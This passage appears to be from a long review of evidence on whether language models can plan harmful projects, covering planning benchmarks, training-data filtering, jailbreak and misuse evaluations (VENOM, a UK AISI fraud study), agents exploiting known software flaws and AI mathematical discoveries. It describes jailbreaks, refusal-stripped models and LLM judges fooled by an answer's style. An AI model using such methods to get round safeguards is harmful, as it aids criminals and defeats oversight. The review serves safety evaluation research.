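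Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the progress to training in which a program checks the model's answers. In 2023, the checker ran alongside the model and reported errors back to it. Now much of the checking happens during training, and the model keeps some of the benefit afterwards.

Even if this explanation is correct, it isn't very reassuring. If approximate retrieval can solve 231 new problems with meaningless names, it covers much more than recalling plans that people have written. The explanation does suggest that models might be weaker at plans that depend on how people will behave, because developers can't check those automatically as they can a puzzle or a piece of code. Skill at formal planning may therefore carry over better to computer tasks than to other projects.

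### Failures in other tests

Other recent results are less favorable and show that some models still depend on familiar names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms in Blocksworld a few at a time while keeping the logic the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model they tested always attempted a plan, but it made more formatting errors and chose more actions that weren't possible at that point.

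Length can be a problem even when the rules are simple. In *SokoBench*, Monti et al. (2026) tested reasoning models on simplified box-pushing puzzles and found that they got consistently worse when the solution needed more than 25 moves. Giving them planning tools helped only modestly. Yet models have produced plans of several hundred steps in other domains, which is hard to explain unless the type of problem matters more than the length. Gemini's results suggest that it does. With familiar names, Gemini solved every spanner problem but only 15 of the 45 box-pushing problems.

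*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested the component skills of planning, such as listing the possible actions in a given state. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%. A model that scores low on such questions may still be able to write a plan, because it needs to find only one action that works and doesn't have to list every possible action.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* distinguishes two planning abilities using the same set of questions. The first is judging whether a single action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging what is reachable, such as whether any sequence of actions could bring about a certain situation. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely affected the second. Asking models to keep notes of their search in files rarely improved overall accuracy. The tests covered only open models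 with up to 27 billion weights, so the largest models may not share this weakness in judging what is reachable. A planner with this weakness may waste a lot of effort on impossible goals, which is less of an obstacle when each attempt takes little effort.

### Planning ability and recognising danger

A plan can reach its goal and still hurt someone. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested language models for this with DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks for robots. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving it on the table and putting it in a drawer both achieve the goal. The model is told that the child is there, but not which action is dangerous.

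The researchers gave 1,044 of the harder tasks to 23 models and scored two abilities separately. Planning ability was the share of tasks for which the model produced a working plan. Danger avoidance was the share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan would have worked. Among 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in planning ability but only 4.5 points in danger avoidance. For example, planning ability rose from 0.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 52.5% in the 405-billion-parameter one, while danger avoidance rose from 41.4% to 52.0%.

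Factors other than size also affected the results. The best open model, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 99.3% on planning, and 47.8 points of that came from turning on its reasoning mode. Its danger avoidance stayed below 57%. Three commercial reasoning models scored higher on danger avoidance, at 71% to 81%, but their developers haven't published enough about the training to explain why.

Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying a model's planning score by its danger-avoidance score gives a close estimate of how often it produces a plan that is both workable and safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, 99.6% times 71.6% is about 71%, almost exactly the observed rate. Nearly all the remaining plans worked but contained a danger. A larger open model can therefore look safer than a smaller one mainly because more of its plans work, even if it is only slightly better at noticing danger.

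This study used only innocent goals, so it doesn't measure how well a model plans intentional harm. It does show that planning ability can grow without a matching ability to recognize how a plan would affect people. A model that doesn't recognize the danger in its own plan can't be relied on to object to it, which matters if a user describes a harmful project as a series of ordinary tasks.

### What formal tests leave out

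In these tests, the model knows every rule and every relevant fact before it starts. Driving to London always gets the truck to London, and no one moves the package in the meantime. A person planning a serious crime has to find out what is possible, often from incomplete or wrong information, and other people may notice and respond. Formal planning tests do not measure how well a model copes with people trying to stop it.

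Making the tasks even slightly more realistic makes them harder. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of their tasks, the average planning score of seven models fell by 15 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its score for avoiding danger fell by 24.4 points. In a real project, almost all possible actions are irrelevant, and there is no list of them to choose from.

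Formal tests leave out some of what models do well. Valmeekam and colleagues provided the list of actions, so models got no credit for knowing what actions are possible, which Kambhampati considers one of their strengths. Corrêa and colleagues required a complete plan in one attempt, whereas an agent at work can try a step, see that it failed and change course. Tests with hidden rules, such as the small games of ARC-AGI-3, come closer to measuring the ability to adapt in this way.

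## Experiments that separate what a model knows from what it can plan

The formal planning tests supplied every fact a model needed. In a real project, a model can also fail because it doesn't know enough, and a single score isn't enough to tell whether it lacked knowledge or planning ability. To separate the two, some researchers trace a model's answers to particular training documents. Others remove a subject from the training data, withhold a key document, or test knowledge and planning separately.

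### Tracing answers to training documents

The direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a particular document is to train the model again without it and compare. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result. Suppose one document had counted slightly more during training. The method estimates how the model's weights would have shifted, and how this shift would have changed the probability of the answer:

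influence = −(∇*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* measures how the model's error on the document changes with each weight, and ∇*f* measures the same for the log-probability of the answer. *H* describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the weights move from their trained values. A score of 1 means that the answer's log-probability rises by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

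In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million sampled training documents influenced the models' responses to 80 questions. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half were simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, or a linear equation.

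The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the sample. The most influential documents for these questions often showed how to do that kind of calculation, using formulae or computer code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, whereas each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents.

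Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason in a way that is unlike retrieval, combining procedures from many documents that contain similar reasoning. Their estimates rely on simplifying assumptions, for example that the layers of a model are independent. But they also tested the method directly on a smaller scale, by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

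This is evidence against the idea that models only look up stored answers. It is weaker evidence about planning, because finding a slope always takes the same steps, which people have written down many times. The study doesn't show whether a model can put familiar steps into an order that nobody has used before.

If developers deleted all the text about one dangerous subject from a model's training data, the model would probably lose facts that appear only in those documents, but it might keep general methods that it could have learned from text about almost anything.

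### Removing a subject from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes several models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, with some biology removed from the training data of all but one. The filtering targeted "dual-use" biology, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone build a weapon. The models had the same design and each trained on 550 billion tokens, so any difference between them should come from the missing text.

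The filter started with a list of terms common in the targeted papers. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged but harmless documents in the final stage of training. Both versions erred on the side of removing too much.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological weapons, to measure how much knowledge remained. The questions are harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

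General knowledge and common sense barely changed. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the training, writes in *Deep Ignorance* that it was surprised removing so much text did so little harm elsewhere.

These were weak models, however. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, which is only slightly better than always picking the longest option. The filter therefore removed a modest amount of knowledge, and the result might be different for a model that would otherwise have learned much more.

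### The same questions with the text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use knowledge they had never stored. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. In the closed-book version, a model received only the question and the options. In the open-book version, it also received the abstract that contained the answer.

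The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book tests but did much better on open-book tests, where they were given text to consult. EleutherAI describes their open-book scores as near the unfiltered model's, though not quite equal. The gap may remain because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

Filtering therefore removed stored knowledge without removing the ability to use retrieved knowledge. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material after training, did impair open-book answers. A filtered model with circuit breaking tended to get the question wrong even when it was given the answer.

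The researchers made the open-book test very easy by asking for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. A good score shows that a model can find the relevant sentence in a paragraph. Someone can look up the maximum load of a pallet rack without knowing how to move a warehouse. The model also received only the right document, whereas a person planning a real project has to find the documents first, and they may contradict each other.

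O'Brien and colleagues also didn't ask the filtered models to plan anything. They tested general ability with questions about school subjects and everyday situations, none of which required a long sequence of dependent steps. The experiment is good evidence that a model can answer questions despite lacking stored knowledge, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could turn the same documents into a workable plan.

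### Could a person use the search tool directly?

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use a model's search tool without the model, so the model is likely to offer limited uplift. This argument is convincing for the questions in their test, because a person who has the right abstract can read the answer in less than a minute.

The argument is less convincing for a project that draws on hundreds of documents, because a person might not know which terms to search for or which of two conflicting papers to trust. Whether a model helps depends on how well it selects and combines what it reads, and a one-paragraph test can't measure that. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that works without a person's direction.

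The open-book result can be useful to a company that keeps its models on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version that can access a database of the missing knowledge. Other users would get the same model without the database.

### Why facts are easier to remove than habits

Filtering has worked less well against other kinds of unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The researchers who ran those studies suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

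O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to precise scientific facts. A model can be rude without knowing anything in particular, but it can't state the result of an experiment unless it has learned or read that result. Such facts appear in only a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove them.

General planning skill is probably more like rudeness in this respect, because people write about putting things in order when they discuss recipes, building sites, software and holidays. If Ruis and colleagues are right that models learn procedures from many documents at once, filtering out biology text would leave most of the text that teaches planning. This is an inference from two separate experiments, neither of which tested it.

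### Protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) examined filtering in models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as text models learn from words. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on data that excluded either all viral proteins or those from narrower groups, such as the viruses that infect humans.

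In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect proteins. The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that reaches 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest size and the largest, while the correlation for a model trained without viruses rose by 0.071. On all other proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

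A larger model therefore couldn't make up for most of what was missing from its data. Maiwald and colleagues note that two earlier studies of text models also found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. These results support a modest version of the sceptical argument, that a model can't simply work out specialised facts nobody gave it. But the filtered models did improve somewhat on viruses they had never seen, so some of what they learned from other proteins carried over.

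The effect was also uneven. At the largest model size, one virus family, which includes HIV, accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss only in this family, and their tests of influenza-type viruses showed almost none. They also found that the loss was easy to reverse. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* similarly describes filtering as a useful first step but not a complete defence.

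These results don't transfer directly to planning by text models. A protein model can't read a paper about a virus, so researchers can't give it reference texts during the test. Predicting the effect of a mutation is also a single judgement, with no steps to put in order.

### How much developers filter

Developers can rely on a model's ignorance of a subject only if they have actually removed that subject from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering harmful content, but none says exactly what it removed or how it checked the effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives slightly more detail about one recent model, whose developers removed sexual content and personal data but had only planned to filter for individual harms.

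*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies the main difficulty with filtering training data as labelling harmful text accurately at scale. It discusses an alternative in which developers steer dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training and then delete that part. In one experiment, a method of this kind still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labelled, which was too few for ordinary filtering.

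*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises another problem with filtering. Much of the relevant knowledge has good uses, and developers really want to control what users can get out of the model, but filtering changes the model's underlying capabilities. The paper still considers filtering the safer choice for now, because safeguards added after training aren't reliable enough.

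### Withholding the description of a software flaw

Experimenters can also keep the model the same and vary what it reads. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) did this with 15 software flaws that were already public. Their agent, built on GPT-4, exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when it had the published description and one (7%) when it didn't.

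A published description of a software flaw usually names the affected program and the type of flaw. It is generally much shorter than attack instructions, so the agent still had to work out most of the steps. GPT-4 seems to have been fairly good at this when it had the description, and very bad at finding and exploiting the flaw without it.

The result fits the idea that harmful ability depends on borrowed knowledge, but this dependence offers little protection when the description is public and some owners haven't installed the fix. The sample was small, and the 87% and 7% figures come from one agent from 2024. Later agents have found flaws that nobody had described to them, so the 7% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

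The experiment doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from planning either. Without the description, the agent had to search a program for an unknown weakness, which requires choosing where to look and when to give up. Removing the description therefore took away a fact and also made the planning harder. In the open-book biology test, by contrast, the task was the same with or without the abstract.

### Scoring criminal knowledge and planning separately

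A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Many safety tests count how often jailbreaks succeed, which doesn't show whether the answers would be useful to a criminal. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore tested knowledge and planning without jailbreaks, using a test they call VENOM.

To test knowledge, the researchers wrote four-option multiple-choice questions based on manuals and underground forums about drugs, weapons and financial fraud. They asked each question three times with the options in a different order, and a model got credit only if it was right every time. To test planning, they took 50 harmful requests and turned each into three harmless tasks meant to have a similar structure. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the plans on a scale from 0 to 1.

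| Model | Knowledge questions right all three times | Completeness of harmless plans | Logic of harmless plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

These knowledge scores are for direct answers with the models' randomness turned off. Yan and colleagues summarise reliable knowledge as 48% to 58% across the three types of crime. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gets half right, the models scored about 62% to 67%. When they answered in their own words, they produced at most 28% of the expected key terms on average.

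The researchers also report that the models answered 82% to 84% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at least once in three attempts. They take this as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge, but guessing is a more likely explanation. Picking at random from four options gives a 58% chance of being right at least once in three tries. A model that knew 55% of the answers and guessed the rest would therefore be right at least once on about 81% of the questions, close to the reported range.

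Their main conclusion is more convincing. Models that answer nearly any harmful request after a jailbreak may still know rather little about the subject, so counting successful jailbreaks overstates the danger. But the models were from 2024, and knowledge scores vary. In a further test of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably answered 67% to 70% of the questions.

### Is a harmless task a fair substitute?

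The planning scores look much better than the knowledge scores, but this doesn't show that models lack only the facts they would need to plan crimes, partly because the scales differ. A planning grade of 0.85 from a model can't be compared directly with a 55% success rate on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

The harmless tasks are also easier because they leave out much of the planning that a crime requires. One example in the paper replaces destroying humanity with eliminating pests. Both involve a target and a method, but pest control is a legal trade with shops, published guides and professionals. Someone planning a crime has to hide what they are doing and get things that nobody will openly sell them. In the pest control task, as in the formal planning tests, nobody tries to stop the plan.

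Yan and colleagues acknowledge that models do better on the harmless versions, because their training covered those subjects and didn't discourage answers. They treat the scores as an upper estimate of what someone might get from a model altered for criminal use. This is reasonable if the two tasks have the same structure. But the researchers used several models to propose and choose the substitutes, and a plan that works for the harmless version might fail for the harmful one.

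The grading is also doubtful, because it may be measuring how much a text looks like a plan. Nearly all the models got similar marks, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored within 0.02 of DeepSeek-V3 on completeness. In Corrêa and colleagues' formal planning tests, by contrast, models ranged from solving nothing to matching specialised software. No validator checked whether the graded plans would work, so Kambhampati's complaint about wedding plans applies here too.

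VENOM gives a reason for caution about using models as judges. Yan and colleagues took harmful answers, replaced all the real information with false information and kept the malicious tone. They had four models apply five published methods for detecting successful jailbreaks to these useless answers. With one method, the models flagged 98% to 100% of them as harmful. With another, the rate ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the model. This was a different task from grading plans, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't one of the judges. But the results show that a model can easily respond to the style of an answer and miss that the content is wrong.

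### Help with fraud, stage by stage

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, instead asked them directly for help with crimes. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. It divides each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, with two prompts for each stage. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios.

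The researchers ran 14 models through these conversations and used GPT-4.1 to score more than 20,000 responses from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether someone could use the response immediately, and "information access" measured whether it went beyond what a web search would easily find. A refusal scored 1 on both, and generic information scored 2.

On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% contained ready-to-use material or better. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models provide limited help with complex fraud.

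These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of ability because a model can score low either by refusing or by not knowing how to help. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, altered so that it rarely refuses, had the highest predicted score for actionability, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest, at 1.45. The smaller model surely doesn't understand fraud better. Across the altered models, 22.5% of responses contained ready-to-use material. Rewording a request for the same information also changed the average score by about a point.

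The comparison with web search is weaker than it sounds because experts judged what a search would probably find, and nobody ran the searches. The researchers list the lack of a measured baseline as a limitation. The study therefore does not measure uplift in the usual sense.

The models also did not have to plan a whole crime, because the testers had already divided it into stages, put the stages in order and written every question. A model could score well by answering each question well, even if it could never have come up with the sequence. The reported comparisons cover models, wordings and types of fraud but not individual stages, so there is no separate score for the planning stage. A high score would therefore be evidence that a model could usefully help a criminal who already has a plan, and a low score is weak evidence that a model couldn't make a plan itself.

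### A more direct test

Answering questions about a subject, with or without a document, is a different skill from planning a project in it. A better experiment would vary knowledge while measuring planning, and could use a harmless subject. Researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data covered warehouse work. Each model would plan the same warehouse move, once with a manual in the prompt and once without, and a validator would check whether each plan worked.

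If the filtered model planned as well as the unfiltered one once it had the manual, a model would not need stored knowledge of the subject to plan in it. If the filtered model answered every question about the manual correctly but its plans still failed, reading the manual would not be enough. The experiment would need considerably more capable models than those of O'Brien and colleagues, which were not trained to follow instructions and probably could not have planned the move under any conditions.

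## Tests on problems no human had solved

To make sure that a model can't borrow an answer, researchers can remove the subject from its training data or ask a question that nobody has answered. An open mathematical problem is the strictest test of whether a model depends on known answers, because there is no known solution to borrow.

Solving an open problem is a much weaker test of whether a model depends on known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem.

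The problem also has to be truly open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

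### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Bloom has since helped Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, build a more careful test. He chose 68 conjectures, statements nobody had proved or disproved, from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. Each had to be hard and interesting enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

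Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models on 68 problems. Each model works as an agent, without human direction or internet access, and has mathematical software and an offline copy of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

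Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, including the official run, the model solved five problems.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
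| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Tree-shaped patterns that a dense network must contain | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How dense a network can be without containing a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI tried most of the other 63 problems two to five times each and got no solution.

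Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, gives an idea of how hard the problems were. It concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Continuing with powers of two gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found such sets whose largest number was only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be above some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set's largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

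Adamczewski and Bloom also compared the repeated solutions. On a first look, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model reproducing one memorized proof would probably have given the same argument each time.

The model therefore worked without a person's direction during the attempt and had no known solution to draw on. It still relied on human mathematics, but it probably learned most of its methods in training rather than from the offline papers. Those papers made no difference to accuracy in an earlier test on other open conjectures. People also chose the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

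A score of 3% may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single release by OpenAI.

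### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, isn't a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI left out those it considered minor.

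Reporting even a rough total of the problems attempted is an improvement over reporting only the successes. When OpenAI published ten results from GPT-6 Astra in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company reported spending less than $2,000 on each but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. Even after a Lean check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

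OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit. Outside checking is slow, partly because some of the papers are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the papers "straight into the bin".

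It is too early to say how many of the manuscripts contain correct new results. The most convincing are probably those that solve problems from Bloom's list. He chose the problems before the release, so OpenAI couldn't select only the ones its model could solve.

### New proofs from existing ideas

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each of the company's ten August results resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Mathematicians then found that two of the most exciting results borrowed recent human ideas without proper credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

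One result gave a better estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. It relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and Miller considers this plagiarism. The other result settled a question about groups, a basic structure in algebra, by combining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result creative. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results' correctness and planned small updates to the paper.

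Regardless of who deserves the credit, nobody had combined the two papers in this way before. The model made something new out of borrowed knowledge, which is impossible according to the second premise of the sceptical argument. The missing citations don't matter for assessing harm, because a method works just as well without them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

Discovery is harder to distinguish from borrowing when the relevant human work is unpublished. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that its model had made a biological discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing.

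Anthropic's researchers asked agents to search an enormous collection of genetic sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave them five known examples. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of these enzymes sits next to an unusual row of repeated DNA.

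Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that messages and other records seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Rodríguez Mestre's research. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

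The records support Mestre's claim that he made the discovery first, but they don't show that his work reached the agents. Mestre himself told CNN that he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took anything, in a report Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more human direction and prior scientific knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the six researchers on Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

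Some information about the system was also public. A 2021 paper had identified the enzyme in one virus and proposed an accompanying RNA, but hadn't described the repeats or the neighbouring partner gene, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes. Patent applications usually become public, so a model might have learned something about the enzymes without access to anyone's private conversations.

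Anthropic has some evidence that its agents found the repeats by reading DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that session records show Claude examining the sequence directly, and that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. They also tested seven Anthropic models on the sequences. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the same DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, the rate for one model fell to 32%, often because it never read a stretch long enough to include two repeats.

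A model that already knew about the repeats could presumably have described them either way. The test is therefore evidence against simple recall, but it doesn't show why the agents found this enzyme interesting among thousands or how much the researchers' instructions helped.

### Evidence that would separate discovery from borrowing

The easiest check would be to ask the model about the enzyme without showing it the neighbouring DNA. If it described the repeats, it must have had stored knowledge of them. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that it lacked the knowledge, since a model may recognise something it can't state when asked.

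Anthropic could also check its training data for "jumbotrons", the nickname Mestre's group gave the enzymes, and let outsiders confirm the result. A stronger test would repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared any drafts. Success would rule out his drafts as a source, but failure would show little because an older model might just be less capable.

To show how much people steered the search, Anthropic would have to publish the exact prompts, any earlier searches that failed, and the researchers' reasons for pursuing one report and not another.

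There is already a hint that a machine can find such a system without text about it. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, a team including Stanford researchers reported similar repeats next to a different family of enzymes, according to Infobae. Their model was trained only on DNA, so it couldn't have relied on a manuscript.

Similar doubts have arisen in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas in its claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI denies this. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the dispute, because that tests only whether the proof is valid, not where its ideas came from.

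### Quick checks and slow experiments

Lean can quickly verify that a proof is correct. GPT-6 Astra went from a bare conjecture to a verified disproof of problem 74 in 15 hours. Anthropic's agents found their enzymes in 21 hours, but nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and finding out will take laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an "interesting pattern" into useful knowledge.

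Protein design shows the same difference in speed. Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its models help people design proteins more efficiently on a computer, but that testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are still far from handling the fiddly tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

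An unreliable model is also far more useful when its answers can be checked quickly. At $300 per attempt, two successes in 68 attempts come to roughly $10,000 per solved problem. This is affordable only because a computer can pick out the two valid proofs. Someone with 68 plausible plans for a physical project, two of which would work, would have to try them to find those two. In a harmful project, each failure would also use up materials and might attract attention. The results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about novel weapons, for which some developers set separate risk thresholds.

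They carry over better to software, where a suspected flaw is often quick to test. An agent looking for unknown flaws has no published description to start from, unlike the agents that exploited known ones. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens finding cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview and prompted the model to ignore easy targets. So people had at least set the standard for what to look for.

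Readers can't tell from a cost how often such searches succeed. They would need to know how many flaws the model reported, what share of them someone outside the company confirmed, and how many searches found nothing. An attacker with a confirmed flaw would still have to choose a target, use the flaw and avoid detection.

The results refute the claim that a model can only repeat answers people already have. They also count against the prediction, drawn from Farrell and colleagues' view, that models do worst on entirely new problems, though people still chose the problems. But for someone planning harm with borrowed methods, a model that solves one famous problem in thirty may be less useful than one that reliably adapts a known method to an ordinary target.

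## Trials that compare people with a model and people with the internet

Someone who wants to do harm with a known method may need help finding it, understanding it and adapting it to their situation. Researchers measure this help in uplift trials. Most published trials concern biological weapons or the laboratory skills they require.

### What the comparison isolates

In the standard design, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. One group has the internet, and the other also has one or more language models. Everyone gets the same task, and experts score the results without knowing who had a model.

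Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be better at the task. Blind scoring prevents an expert who worries about AI from giving a plan a higher mark because a model helped with it. Without the internet-only group, researchers would credit the model with everything its user could have found through a search engine.

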